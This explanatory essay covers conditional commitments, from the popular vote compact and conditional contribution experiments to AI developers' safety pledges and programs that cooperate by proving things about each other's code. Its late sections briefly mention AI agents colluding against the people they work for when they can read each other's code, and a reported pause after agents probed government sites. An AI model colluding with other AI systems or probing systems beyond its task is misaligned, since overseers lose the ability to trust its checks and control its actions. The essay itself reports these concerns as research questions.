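Virginia joined the National Popular Vote compact in April 2026, bringing the membership to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes (NPR, *Virginia joins a national effort*, 2026). The total was still 222 after the November midterm elections, when Williams (2026), in *National Popular Vote Compact Moves Closer to 270 Votes*, suggested that Democratic victories in several states could give the compact new momentum. Two weeks later, Lopez (2026), in *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach*, reported that it could soon reach a critical milestone, although hurdles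 remained.

One hurdle is that not everybody wants the joint outcome. NPR cites a Pew survey in which eight in ten Democrats favoured replacing the Electoral College with a popular vote, compared with 46 per cent of Republicans. Enforcement is also uncertain. NPR expects legal challenges if the compact reaches 270 electoral votes, and nobody yet knows whether every member would comply if its own voters preferred the loser.

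### Letting each person choose a threshold

The mayor and the compact set one threshold for everybody, but A, B, C and D each had their own. The *binary conditional contribution mechanism* lets every participant name a threshold, then requires contributions from the largest group in which every member's threshold is met. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each person offers to contribute if at least k people contribute in total. In an earlier working paper, *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), the threshold counts only the *other* contributors, as in the four-person example.

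Under Reischmann's formula, the number of contributors is the largest k for which at least k people require fewer than k others to contribute. Suppose A and B each require one other contributor, C requires two and D requires four. Three people require fewer than three others, so k can be 3. It can't be 4, because only three people require fewer than four others. A, B and C therefore contribute.

He tested the mechanism on 195 participants in Heidelberg, mostly students, who played in fixed groups of five for twenty rounds. In each round, a player had 10 points to keep or invest in a common project, and each player's investment gave 6 points to every member of the group. A player therefore lost 4 points by investing, while the group gained 20. In some groups, players chose whether to invest. In the others, each player either named the number of other investors she required, from none to all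 four, or refused to invest, and a computer used these answers to determine who invested.

| Other investors each player requires | Who invests | Points for each investor | Points for each non-investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | all five | 30 | – |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, refuses | four | 24 | 34 |
| 2, 2, 2, refuses, refuses | three | 18 | 28 |
| 3, 3, 3, refuses, refuses | nobody | – | 10 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, refuses | nobody | – | 10 |

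When all players knew that everyone benefited from the project, 93 per cent of them invested in the last ten rounds under the conditional rule, compared with 60 per cent when they chose directly. In other groups, each player had a 20 per cent chance of gaining nothing from the project, and nobody knew which players these were. Among those who did benefit, 81 per cent invested under the conditional rule and 53 per cent when they chose directly.

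In the early rounds, investment was about equally common under both rules. It then declined where players chose directly and held up or rose where they set conditions. Reischmann explains how a group can improve step by step. Suppose three players each require two others and the remaining two refuse, as in the third row. The two who refuse get 28 points each. Either can safely change her message to "only if all four others invest", because this has no effect unless everyone invests, in which case she gets 30. If both change their messages, everyone invests.

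He predicts that groups will settle only on *efficient* outcomes, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Fourteen of the twenty groups using the rule settled on one outcome by the end, and all fourteen outcomes were efficient. However, only about half of the messages fit the model, so it predicted the final outcomes better than the messages that led to them.

The advantage may depend on how much players know about one another. Oechssler, Reischmann and Andis Sofianos later tested a more general version in which each player could make two offers (*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, 2022). With complete information, the mechanism again raised contributions, and almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient. When players lacked information about one another, simple voluntary contributions did equally well.

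### Asking for too much

The table also shows why a player might not reveal her true threshold. Suppose all five players would be content to invest together for 30 points each. If one refuses and the other four invest without her, she gets 34 and they get 24 each. The four have some reason to accept this, because they would each get only 10 if nobody invested.

The other four players could respond by each pledging to invest only if all the others do. The holdout would then get 30 points if she invested and 10 if she didn't. But each of the four loses 14 points in every round that she holds out, and she may hope that they will give in first. In the groups where each player had a 20 per cent chance of gaining nothing from the project, the chance that all five benefited was 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. In the other two-thirds of cases, at least one player had no reason to invest, so a demand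 for unanimity would have stopped everyone from investing even though nobody was bluffing.

C is also tempted to overstate. If C asked for three others instead of two, A and B would still act, and C might benefit without contributing. A and B could prevent this by each asking for two others, but if C really were unwilling, they would lose the chance to act as a pair. And if A asked for three others in the hope of drawing in D, nobody would act. D would drop out, then A, leaving C with only B. C would then drop out too, leaving B alone.

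Cooperation broke down in this way in some Heidelberg groups near the end. Where players didn't know who benefited, a few tried to free-ride on an arrangement that couldn't work without them, which stopped everyone else from investing. Reischmann considers this a mistake because these players also harmed themselves.

### Conditions on commitments

The "largest group" rule works because every condition has the form "at least so many". Other kinds of conditions may be impossible to satisfy together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Likewise, if the first player in a prisoner's dilemma commits to doing what the second does, and the second commits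 to doing the opposite of what the first does, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. They call a commitment a *device*, and it must specify exactly one action for every device the other player might choose. If the players choose devices d₁ and d₂, player 1's action is R₁(d₁, d₂) and player 2's is R₂(d₁, d₂). Both actions are defined in terms of the devices and not in terms of each other, so the definitions cannot be circular.

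The shops can use this method if their promises refer to the price printed in the competitor's advertisement. Both advertisements list $500, so both shops sell at $450. Reischmann's rule meets the same requirement because the computer reads the players' thresholds before anyone has invested. Velleman had A make her walk conditional on B's commitment for a similar reason.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. The lawyers know each other's types. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, both cooperate. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gains nothing, because the other side becomes aggressive too. Unlike Fiona's conditional pledge, a flexible lawyer would take advantage of a spouse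 who cooperated unconditionally, so hiring one is never worse than the alternatives. It is still an equilibrium for both spouses to hire tough lawyers.

The paper's main theorem covers every game with two players and finitely many actions. It concerns any average payoffs that the players could achieve together, as long as each gets at least what the other can't stop her from getting. There is a set of devices under which all such payoffs are equilibria, and each player remains free to play without a commitment. (Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.)

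Each device in the proof has three parts: a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans differ, both players use their fallback actions. If the plans match, the players add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to make the random choice that the plan requires. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 would give 0.3. Neither player can rig the result if the other picks a number at random.

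In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Both defect if they name different plans. "Both cooperate" is an equilibrium plan, because a player who named another plan would get 1 instead of 3. Another equilibrium plan has A defect and B cooperate if the random number is below 0.5, and both cooperate otherwise. Under this plan, A can expect 3.5 and B only 1.5. B would prefer an equal plan, but if A has named this one, B gets 1 by naming any other.

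Many outcomes are possible because the same threat can hold almost any plan in place. This solves the problem of keeping an agreement but makes it harder to predict which one the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking, but probably will if they can talk, even if what they say isn't binding. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information, who can also reveal it conditionally.

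### What the pledges require

In the Heidelberg experiment, a computer moved the points, so nobody could break a pledge. It also recorded exactly who had invested, and the experimenter chose the rule, so the participants didn't have to agree on one. Outside the laboratory, people have to enforce the pledges, check who has contributed, and agree on a rule themselves.

In a preliminary paper, *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) tries to do without a central enforcer. With climate treaties in mind, he suggests that each country could use its own laws to bind itself to act if the others' contributions reached a certain level. Each would submit two conditional offers, one to protect the current arrangement and one to propose something better. A mechanism would pick an outcome compatible with at least one offer from every country, or return everyone to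 business as usual if there was none. In a single round, doing nothing is still an equilibrium, but he proves that repeated rounds lead to efficient outcomes, even in stag hunts with Aumann's incentives, provided that countries react rather short-sightedly to the last round and avoid offers that could leave them worse off.

National laws could replace an international court only if governments couldn't easily repeal them and outsiders could check what each country had done. The countries would also have to accept the mechanism, and agreeing on a rule can itself be a coordination problem. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let laboratory groups form institutions that changed the rules of the game, for instance by enforcing commitments to cooperate. Earlier experiments had found that this helped small groups, but such institutions almost never formed when groups grew from four people to eight or twelve.

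### Pledges by AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI models face the same difficulties, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

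This condition depends on who is ahead, not on whether the competitor also pauses. If two rivals both adopted it, they could never both pause under it at the same time, because only one can be well ahead. "We will pause if you pause" would at least allow them to stop together.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic publicly committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised that his company would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Going first is easier with evaluators than with a slowdown, because a company presumably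 risks less by hosting evaluators alone than by slowing down alone.

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after safety incidents. It would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, so the pause didn't depend on what its rivals did. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

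Embedded evaluators and auditors could help check whether each company keeps a conditional pledge to slow down. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as slowing down, how many of them must join before the pledge takes effect, and who would penalise a company that broke it. The number matters because the companies don't all want the same thing. In mid-September Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A pledge that required every large developer to join might therefore never take effect, while one with a lower threshold could commit its signatories to slowing down even if Meta didn't.

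## Programs that cooperate by proving that the other will

A contract binds Susan and Roberto only if a court will enforce it. A player can bind herself without a court by handing her decision to a computer program, which does whatever its code specifies. If the other player's program can read that code before acting, it can check what she has committed to do. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if the players will never meet again.

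### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose Fiona and Alan each submit a program to play their prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program reads the full text of the other, then cooperates or defects. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when Ken Binmore considered players who exchange their code before a game. Binmore thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational, but J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that achieves it.

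Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz all used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The program contains instructions for rebuilding its own text, because a complete copy of itself would have to contain another copy, and so on. If Fiona and Alan both submit this program, they get 3 each. If Alan submits anything else, Fiona's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

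Velleman rejected Howard's idea of comparing wording because the same words can mean different things. A more serious problem for programs is that two of them can do the same thing but be written differently. If Alan's text has one extra space, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the same would happen if one player wrote in C++ and the other in Python. Fiona could give her program a list of other texts to accept, but she would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

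A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the other program to find out, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues instead have their programs look for a proof that the other will cooperate.

### Two programs that each need a proof

The program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Mathematicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms are strong enough to prove facts about what programs do and about which statements have proofs.

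FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if there is a proof that the other will. Neither has an instruction to cooperate without a proof, so it seems that both must fail to find one and defect.

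Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof of this to Vladimir Slepnev. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen consider the question all got it wrong at first.

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □x for "there is a proof of x in Peano Arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □x → x, then it proves x.

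The arrow means "if … then", so □x → x means that if x is provable, x is true. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this for every x, though it may sound safe to assert. Critch shows why using the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. Peano Arithmetic can prove the corresponding claim about the FairBots because it follows from their code.

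Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows, and Peano Arithmetic can prove every line:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. If there is a proof that one FairBot cooperates, the other's code makes it cooperate.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate can easily be turned into a proof about either one.
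4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as x.

Since Peano Arithmetic proves line 5, each FairBot's search will find a proof that the other cooperates, and both will cooperate.

### Why the proof isn't circular

According to line 4, both programs would cooperate if there were a proof that they do. Löb's theorem removes this condition. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline how the proof of the theorem avoids assuming its conclusion. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, which a standard technique in logic makes possible. S is the sentence "If S is provable, then both programs cooperate."

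1. Suppose that S is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so it is also provable that S is provable. Putting these two facts together gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, their code makes them do so. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate.
3. But this is what S states, so steps 1 and 2 have proved S.
4. S is therefore provable, and by step 2 both programs cooperate.

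Step 1 supposes that S is provable just to show what would follow, which is the usual way to prove an "if" statement. The argument relies only on what the programs would do if there were a proof that they cooperate, which anyone can read in their code. It doesn't assume that such a proof exists or that the programs cooperate.

The programs rely on the claim "if x is provable, then x". This is a substantial claim, and the programmers had to write the code in a particular way to make it provable. Roth's objection that two conditional intentions can reduce to an empty "if x, then x" therefore doesn't apply here.

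Requiring a proof also removes the underdetermination, because FairBot's rule is "A acts if and only if it is provable that B acts" rather than "A acts if and only if B acts". If both FairBots defected, they would break this rule, because there is a proof that they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that rules of this kind, which mention the other's actions only inside statements about what is provable, always have exactly one solution. In their view, FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, and this breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which look equally consistent at first.

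### Exploitation and PrudentBot

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. If Fiona submits FairBot and Alan submits a program that defects against it, he gets 1 instead of the 3 he could have had by submitting FairBot too. Both players submitting FairBot is therefore a program equilibrium.

This equilibrium is much less fragile than the one between exact copies. FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, provided both can prove everything provable in some shared system strong enough for Löb's argument. The two systems can even contradict each other on other matters.

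Barasz and colleagues nevertheless consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 3, but it could get 4 by defecting, because CooperateBot cooperates regardless. They warn against finding this flaw admirable by thinking of CooperateBot as a trusting person. They imagine somebody with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, he is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but nobody would repay the virus by going out and infecting his friends.

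Their program PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in a slightly stronger system that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot pass both tests.

The second test needs a stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if Peano Arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires ruling out a contradiction, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. The stronger system adds that consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for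 both tests, it couldn't cooperate even with itself.

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left against each opponent, using the same prisoner's dilemma as before.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | An exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact-copy program | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
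| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but it isn't the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot would defect against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. For any program, somebody could write an opponent that punishes it specifically, so no program is best against all opponents.

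Both players submitting DefectBot is still an equilibrium, since nothing Alan submits can make Fiona's DefectBot cooperate. But he loses nothing by submitting FairBot or PrudentBot instead, because either would also get 1 against it. Likewise, a player lost nothing by making a conditional pledge when the other refused to make one.

### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a result that leads to cooperation without such a sentence. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it with a group of people, where x is the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. He calls the group *trustworthy* if □x → x, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will.

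Payor's lemma is that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable. In Critch's terms, if it is provable that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy, then it is provable that the group will cooperate. The proof has six steps:

1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. (If x is true, then "if anything at all, then x" is true as well.)
2. □x → □(□x → x). If there is a proof that the group cooperates, step 1 turns it into a proof that the group is trustworthy.
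3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy.
4. □x → x. By steps 2 and 3, a proof that the group cooperates would lead it to cooperate, so the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). Step 4 has just been proved, so the group's trustworthiness is provable.
6. x. By steps 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

Löb's theorem applies to agents that act if they have a proof that everyone will act, while Payor's lemma applies to agents that act if they have a proof that such a proof would lead everyone to act. The online post *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes the first strategy as making belief lead to the desired result, and the second as making trust lead to it.

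Suppose that each member of a group follows the rule "I will cooperate if it is provable that a proof of everyone's cooperation would make everyone cooperate". Together, these rules imply that everyone cooperates if the group can be proved trustworthy in this sense. The lemma assumes this implication, so it follows that everyone cooperates, however large the group is. A commenter on the post compares this to people finding it easier to sign an assurance contract than to donate to a project unconditionally.

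When □ means provability, the two conditions are much the same, because Löb's theorem implies that trustworthiness is provable only when cooperation is. Payor's lemma mainly gives a simpler proof in that case. The difference matters more when agents must act on uncertain beliefs.

### Programs that have to stop searching

FairBot should defect if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, it would search forever, because there are infinitely many possible proofs to check. Critch therefore studied a version that checks only proofs with at most k characters. He counts characters rather than lines because a single line of a proof can be too long for any computer to store. Critch, Dennis and Russell call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

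If k is too small, two DUPOCs defect because no proof of cooperation is short enough. It might seem that they would defect for every k, because the proof would apparently have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on, which would be too long for any limit.

Critch showed that this is wrong by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about programs whose search limit is k, such as "two DUPOCs with limit k cooperate". Suppose it is provable that, for all large enough k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold.

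The proof is short enough to fit within the limit because a single argument covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular pair of programs mainly requires writing down their value of k, which takes 13 digits if the limit is a trillion characters. As k increases, the limit soon far exceeds the length of the proof. The self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs.

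Critch proved that any two programs, even if their code differs, will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. The limits on their proof searches must be large enough and must leave extra room for opponents with longer code.

### When the kinder rule does worse

Critch, Dennis and Russell compare DUPOC with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will defect against it.

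CUPOD sounds kinder. It never takes advantage of a program that cooperates, whereas DUPOC only makes sure that nobody takes advantage of it. But two CUPODs with large limits defect against each other:

1. If there is a short enough proof that both CUPODs defect, each will find it and defect.
2. "Both CUPODs defect" is therefore a statement that is true if it has a short enough proof.
3. By Critch's theorem, it has one when k is large.
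4. Both programs find the proof and defect.

This is the same argument that shows two DUPOCs cooperate, with the actions swapped. Each program takes one action only if it finds a proof (cooperation for DUPOC, defection for CUPOD), and by Löb's theorem it takes that action when it meets its copy.

Raising CUPOD's limit on proof length can turn cooperation into defection. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two CUPODs also cooperate when their limits are too small for them to prove much about each other, but both defect when the limits are large, which leaves them worse off.

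Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen between organisations that can inspect each other's rules. If two companies cooperate by default but are ready to stop once they are sure the other will stop, letting each inspect the other's rules could make their suspicion self-fulfilling. They suggest that such companies adopt policies like DUPOC's before allowing inspection. Each would then cooperate once it had good evidence that the other was going to, and a joint statement describing both policies might supply that evidence. Their suggestion isn't a theorem, because companies don't decide what to do by searching for proofs in arithmetic.

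Critch and colleagues also describe a program that comes closer to "I will if you will". It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Two such programs also cooperate with each other, though they seem bound to wait for each other. A short proof that both cooperate would also prove that each one's cooperation implies the other's, so both would cooperate. Critch's theorem then applies as before. The program also cooperates with DUPOC.

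### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that if DUPOC met CUPOD, DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions, but swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. A proof about one action might therefore fit within the length limit while the matching proof about the other is too long.

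Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solve this problem by designing a proof system that treats the actions alike. They add a symbol for each action to Peano Arithmetic, with an axiom stating that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then always gives another valid proof of the same length. The result follows in four steps:

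1. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it, while CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects against it.
2. Swapping the two actions everywhere turns each of these statements into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC would then have found a proof of something false, which is impossible if the system proves only true statements.
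4. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0.

This holds for every k, as long as both programs have the same limit. It applies to this particular proof system, and a less symmetrical one might need a different argument.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a programming language whose core program, or kernel, verifies every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, while the researchers designed the definitions and decided what to prove. Because of the kernel's checks, readers don't need to trust the agents. However, the kernel can't check whether the definitions describe the intended programs, so people still have to do that.

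Such checking is useful because experts in this field often guess wrong. One of the programs that Critch and colleagues describe defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They present its behaviour against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, as an easy exercise with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues refute this. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove that "if it cooperates, CooperateBot defects", which would make it defect. By Critch's theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so the program defects.

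### Proving that a search will fail

Even these methods leave some matches undecided, because one program's behaviour depends on another's failure to find a proof, and that failure may be hard to prove. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against a copy of itself, and cooperates if it finds one. If there were such a proof, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. There is therefore no such proof, so the program defects, but its defection cannot be proved within k characters.

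This matters when DUPOC meets a program that cooperates with everybody unless it can prove that its opponent is exactly CUPOD. DUPOC isn't CUPOD, so the other program's search fails and it cooperates. But DUPOC will cooperate in return only if it can prove, within k characters, that the other program's search through proofs of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, because that depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no short contradictions. If the proof exists, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects and gets 4.

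PrudentBot relied on a stronger proof system to prove that searches would fail. Critch and colleagues left open whether a version of PrudentBot with limited proofs exists. Duclaux and colleagues point out that programs with limited proofs can't avoid the problem by using a stronger proof system and need a larger limit instead.

### What the programs need

Each program must be able to read the code that the other player actually runs. If Alan could show Fiona's program a FairBot and then run DefectBot, he would get 4 and she would get 0. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their setup. They don't think the results apply directly to people, whose ability to read each other is far more limited, and say applying them to governments or companies wouldn't be straightforward either.

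Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI Safety* that AI agents that can read each other's code might use that ability to collude against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues have the same concern about safety methods in which AI systems check one another.

The proofs also have to be reliable. If a bug in the proof checker let it accept a proof of something false, FairBot could cooperate with a defector. The other program must also be legible. If its code is so tangled that no proof fits within the limit, DUPOC defects, even if the other program would have cooperated. *Comparing Payor & Löb* adds that small differences in the strength of the programs' proof systems can decide whether they cooperate, even if each system is almost certainly sound.

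Critch's theorem guarantees cooperation above some limit but doesn't give a practical figure for it, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem. The search may also take far too long, because the time needed to try every possible text grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs can search in a better order. If both happened to check the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second.

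Even unlimited computing power would not help Sally and Joe choose a button. Suppose Sally's program presses red if it can prove that Joe's will, and otherwise presses blue. Joe's program presses blue if it can prove that Sally's will, and otherwise presses red. Two copies of either program would press the same button, but these two programs might not. Sally and Joe would need a reason to build their programs around the same colour, which brings back the problem of focal points. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot don't resolve conflicts between several good outcomes.

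### Acting without certainty

A stag hunter needs to be only 75 per cent sure that her partner will cooperate, but DUPOC defects unless it can prove that its opponent will, even if cooperation is nearly certain. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that allows for random behaviour. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q itself. If q is 90 per cent, two copies with large enough limits on their proof searches both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time. But each program still relies on a proof about the other's probability of cooperating.

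The problem is harder when a program has no proof and can only estimate what the other will do. Levine suggests logical induction, in which a program assigns probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved and updates them as it finds more proofs. This could give DUPOC reasonable confidence in its opponent, but it doesn't settle whether two such programs would cooperate.

Löb's theorem fails if "provable" is replaced with "probable". Suppose an agent believes a statement when she gives it a probability above 90 per cent. She may think x very unlikely and know that she doesn't believe it. She can then be confident that "if I believe x, x is true", because the "if" part is false. The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would require her to believe x, even though she thinks it very unlikely.

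Payor's lemma may still hold after the change. Step 2 of the usual proof relies on the rule that anyone who believes "if a, then b" and believes a must also believe b. This rule fails for probabilities. If both beliefs are just above 90 per cent, b is only guaranteed a probability above 80 per cent. But the post *probabilistic payor lemma* shows that step 2 doesn't need the rule. "If x is believed, x is true" follows logically from x, so it must be at least as probable as x. If the probability of x is above the threshold, so is the probability of this claim, and the rest of the proof still works.

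According to the post, the assumptions may be inconsistent, because they describe probabilities for statements that may be about those same probabilities. The lemma still requires a proof that the agents will cooperate if they are confident enough that the group is trustworthy. Programs that can read each other's decision rules might be able to prove this, but an agent that can only guess at the other's rule can't.

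## Simulation, similarity and the choice among programs

A program that can't prove anything about its opponent can still run the opponent's code and copy its action. If Fiona and Alan both submit such programs, the programs deadlock, because each waits for the other's answer. Copying would work if Alan could read Fiona's program before he wrote his own, since he would then do best to submit a program that cooperates.

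### A small chance of going first

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a random choice. His "grounded" program has two steps:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

When two grounded programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. The program that simulated it copies this action, as does every program further back, so both players cooperate. The chance that a chain continues for n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the programs are certain to halt. If m is the average number of programs in a chain, then m = 1 + (1 − e)m, because every chain has a first program, which starts a further chain of the same average length with probability 1 − e, and so m = 1/e.

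The random choice also removes the underdetermination. Let a be the probability that Fiona's program cooperates and b the probability that Alan's does. Pure copying gives a = b and b = a, which any shared value satisfies. For two grounded programs, the equations are:

a = e + (1 − e)b, and b = e + (1 − e)a.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that a and b must be equal, and substituting then gives a = 1. One grounded program is enough if the other simply copies. If the programs instead defected outright with probability e, the same argument shows that both would always defect, so the designer selects the outcome by choosing the action in step 1.

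Alan might try to exploit Fiona's grounded program. Suppose his program cooperates with probability p, so hers cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. In their prisoner's dilemma, her cooperation is worth 3 to him whatever he does, and his own cooperation costs him 1. His payoff is therefore

1 + 3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)p.

If e is below 2/3, his payoff rises with p, so he does best by always cooperating, which gives him 3. If e is exactly 2/3, he gets 3 whatever he does, and if e is above 2/3, he does better by defecting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit.

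This calculation holds only if Alan's program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in simulations and defect when the payoffs were real. It can't, because Fiona's program gives it the same input in the simulation as it receives in the real game.

A smaller e makes the grounded program harder to exploit but slower to reach a decision:

| e | Average chain when two grounded programs meet | Payoff for always defecting against a grounded program | Grounded program's payoff against that defector |
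|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 programs | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 programs | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 programs | 1.03 | 0.99 |

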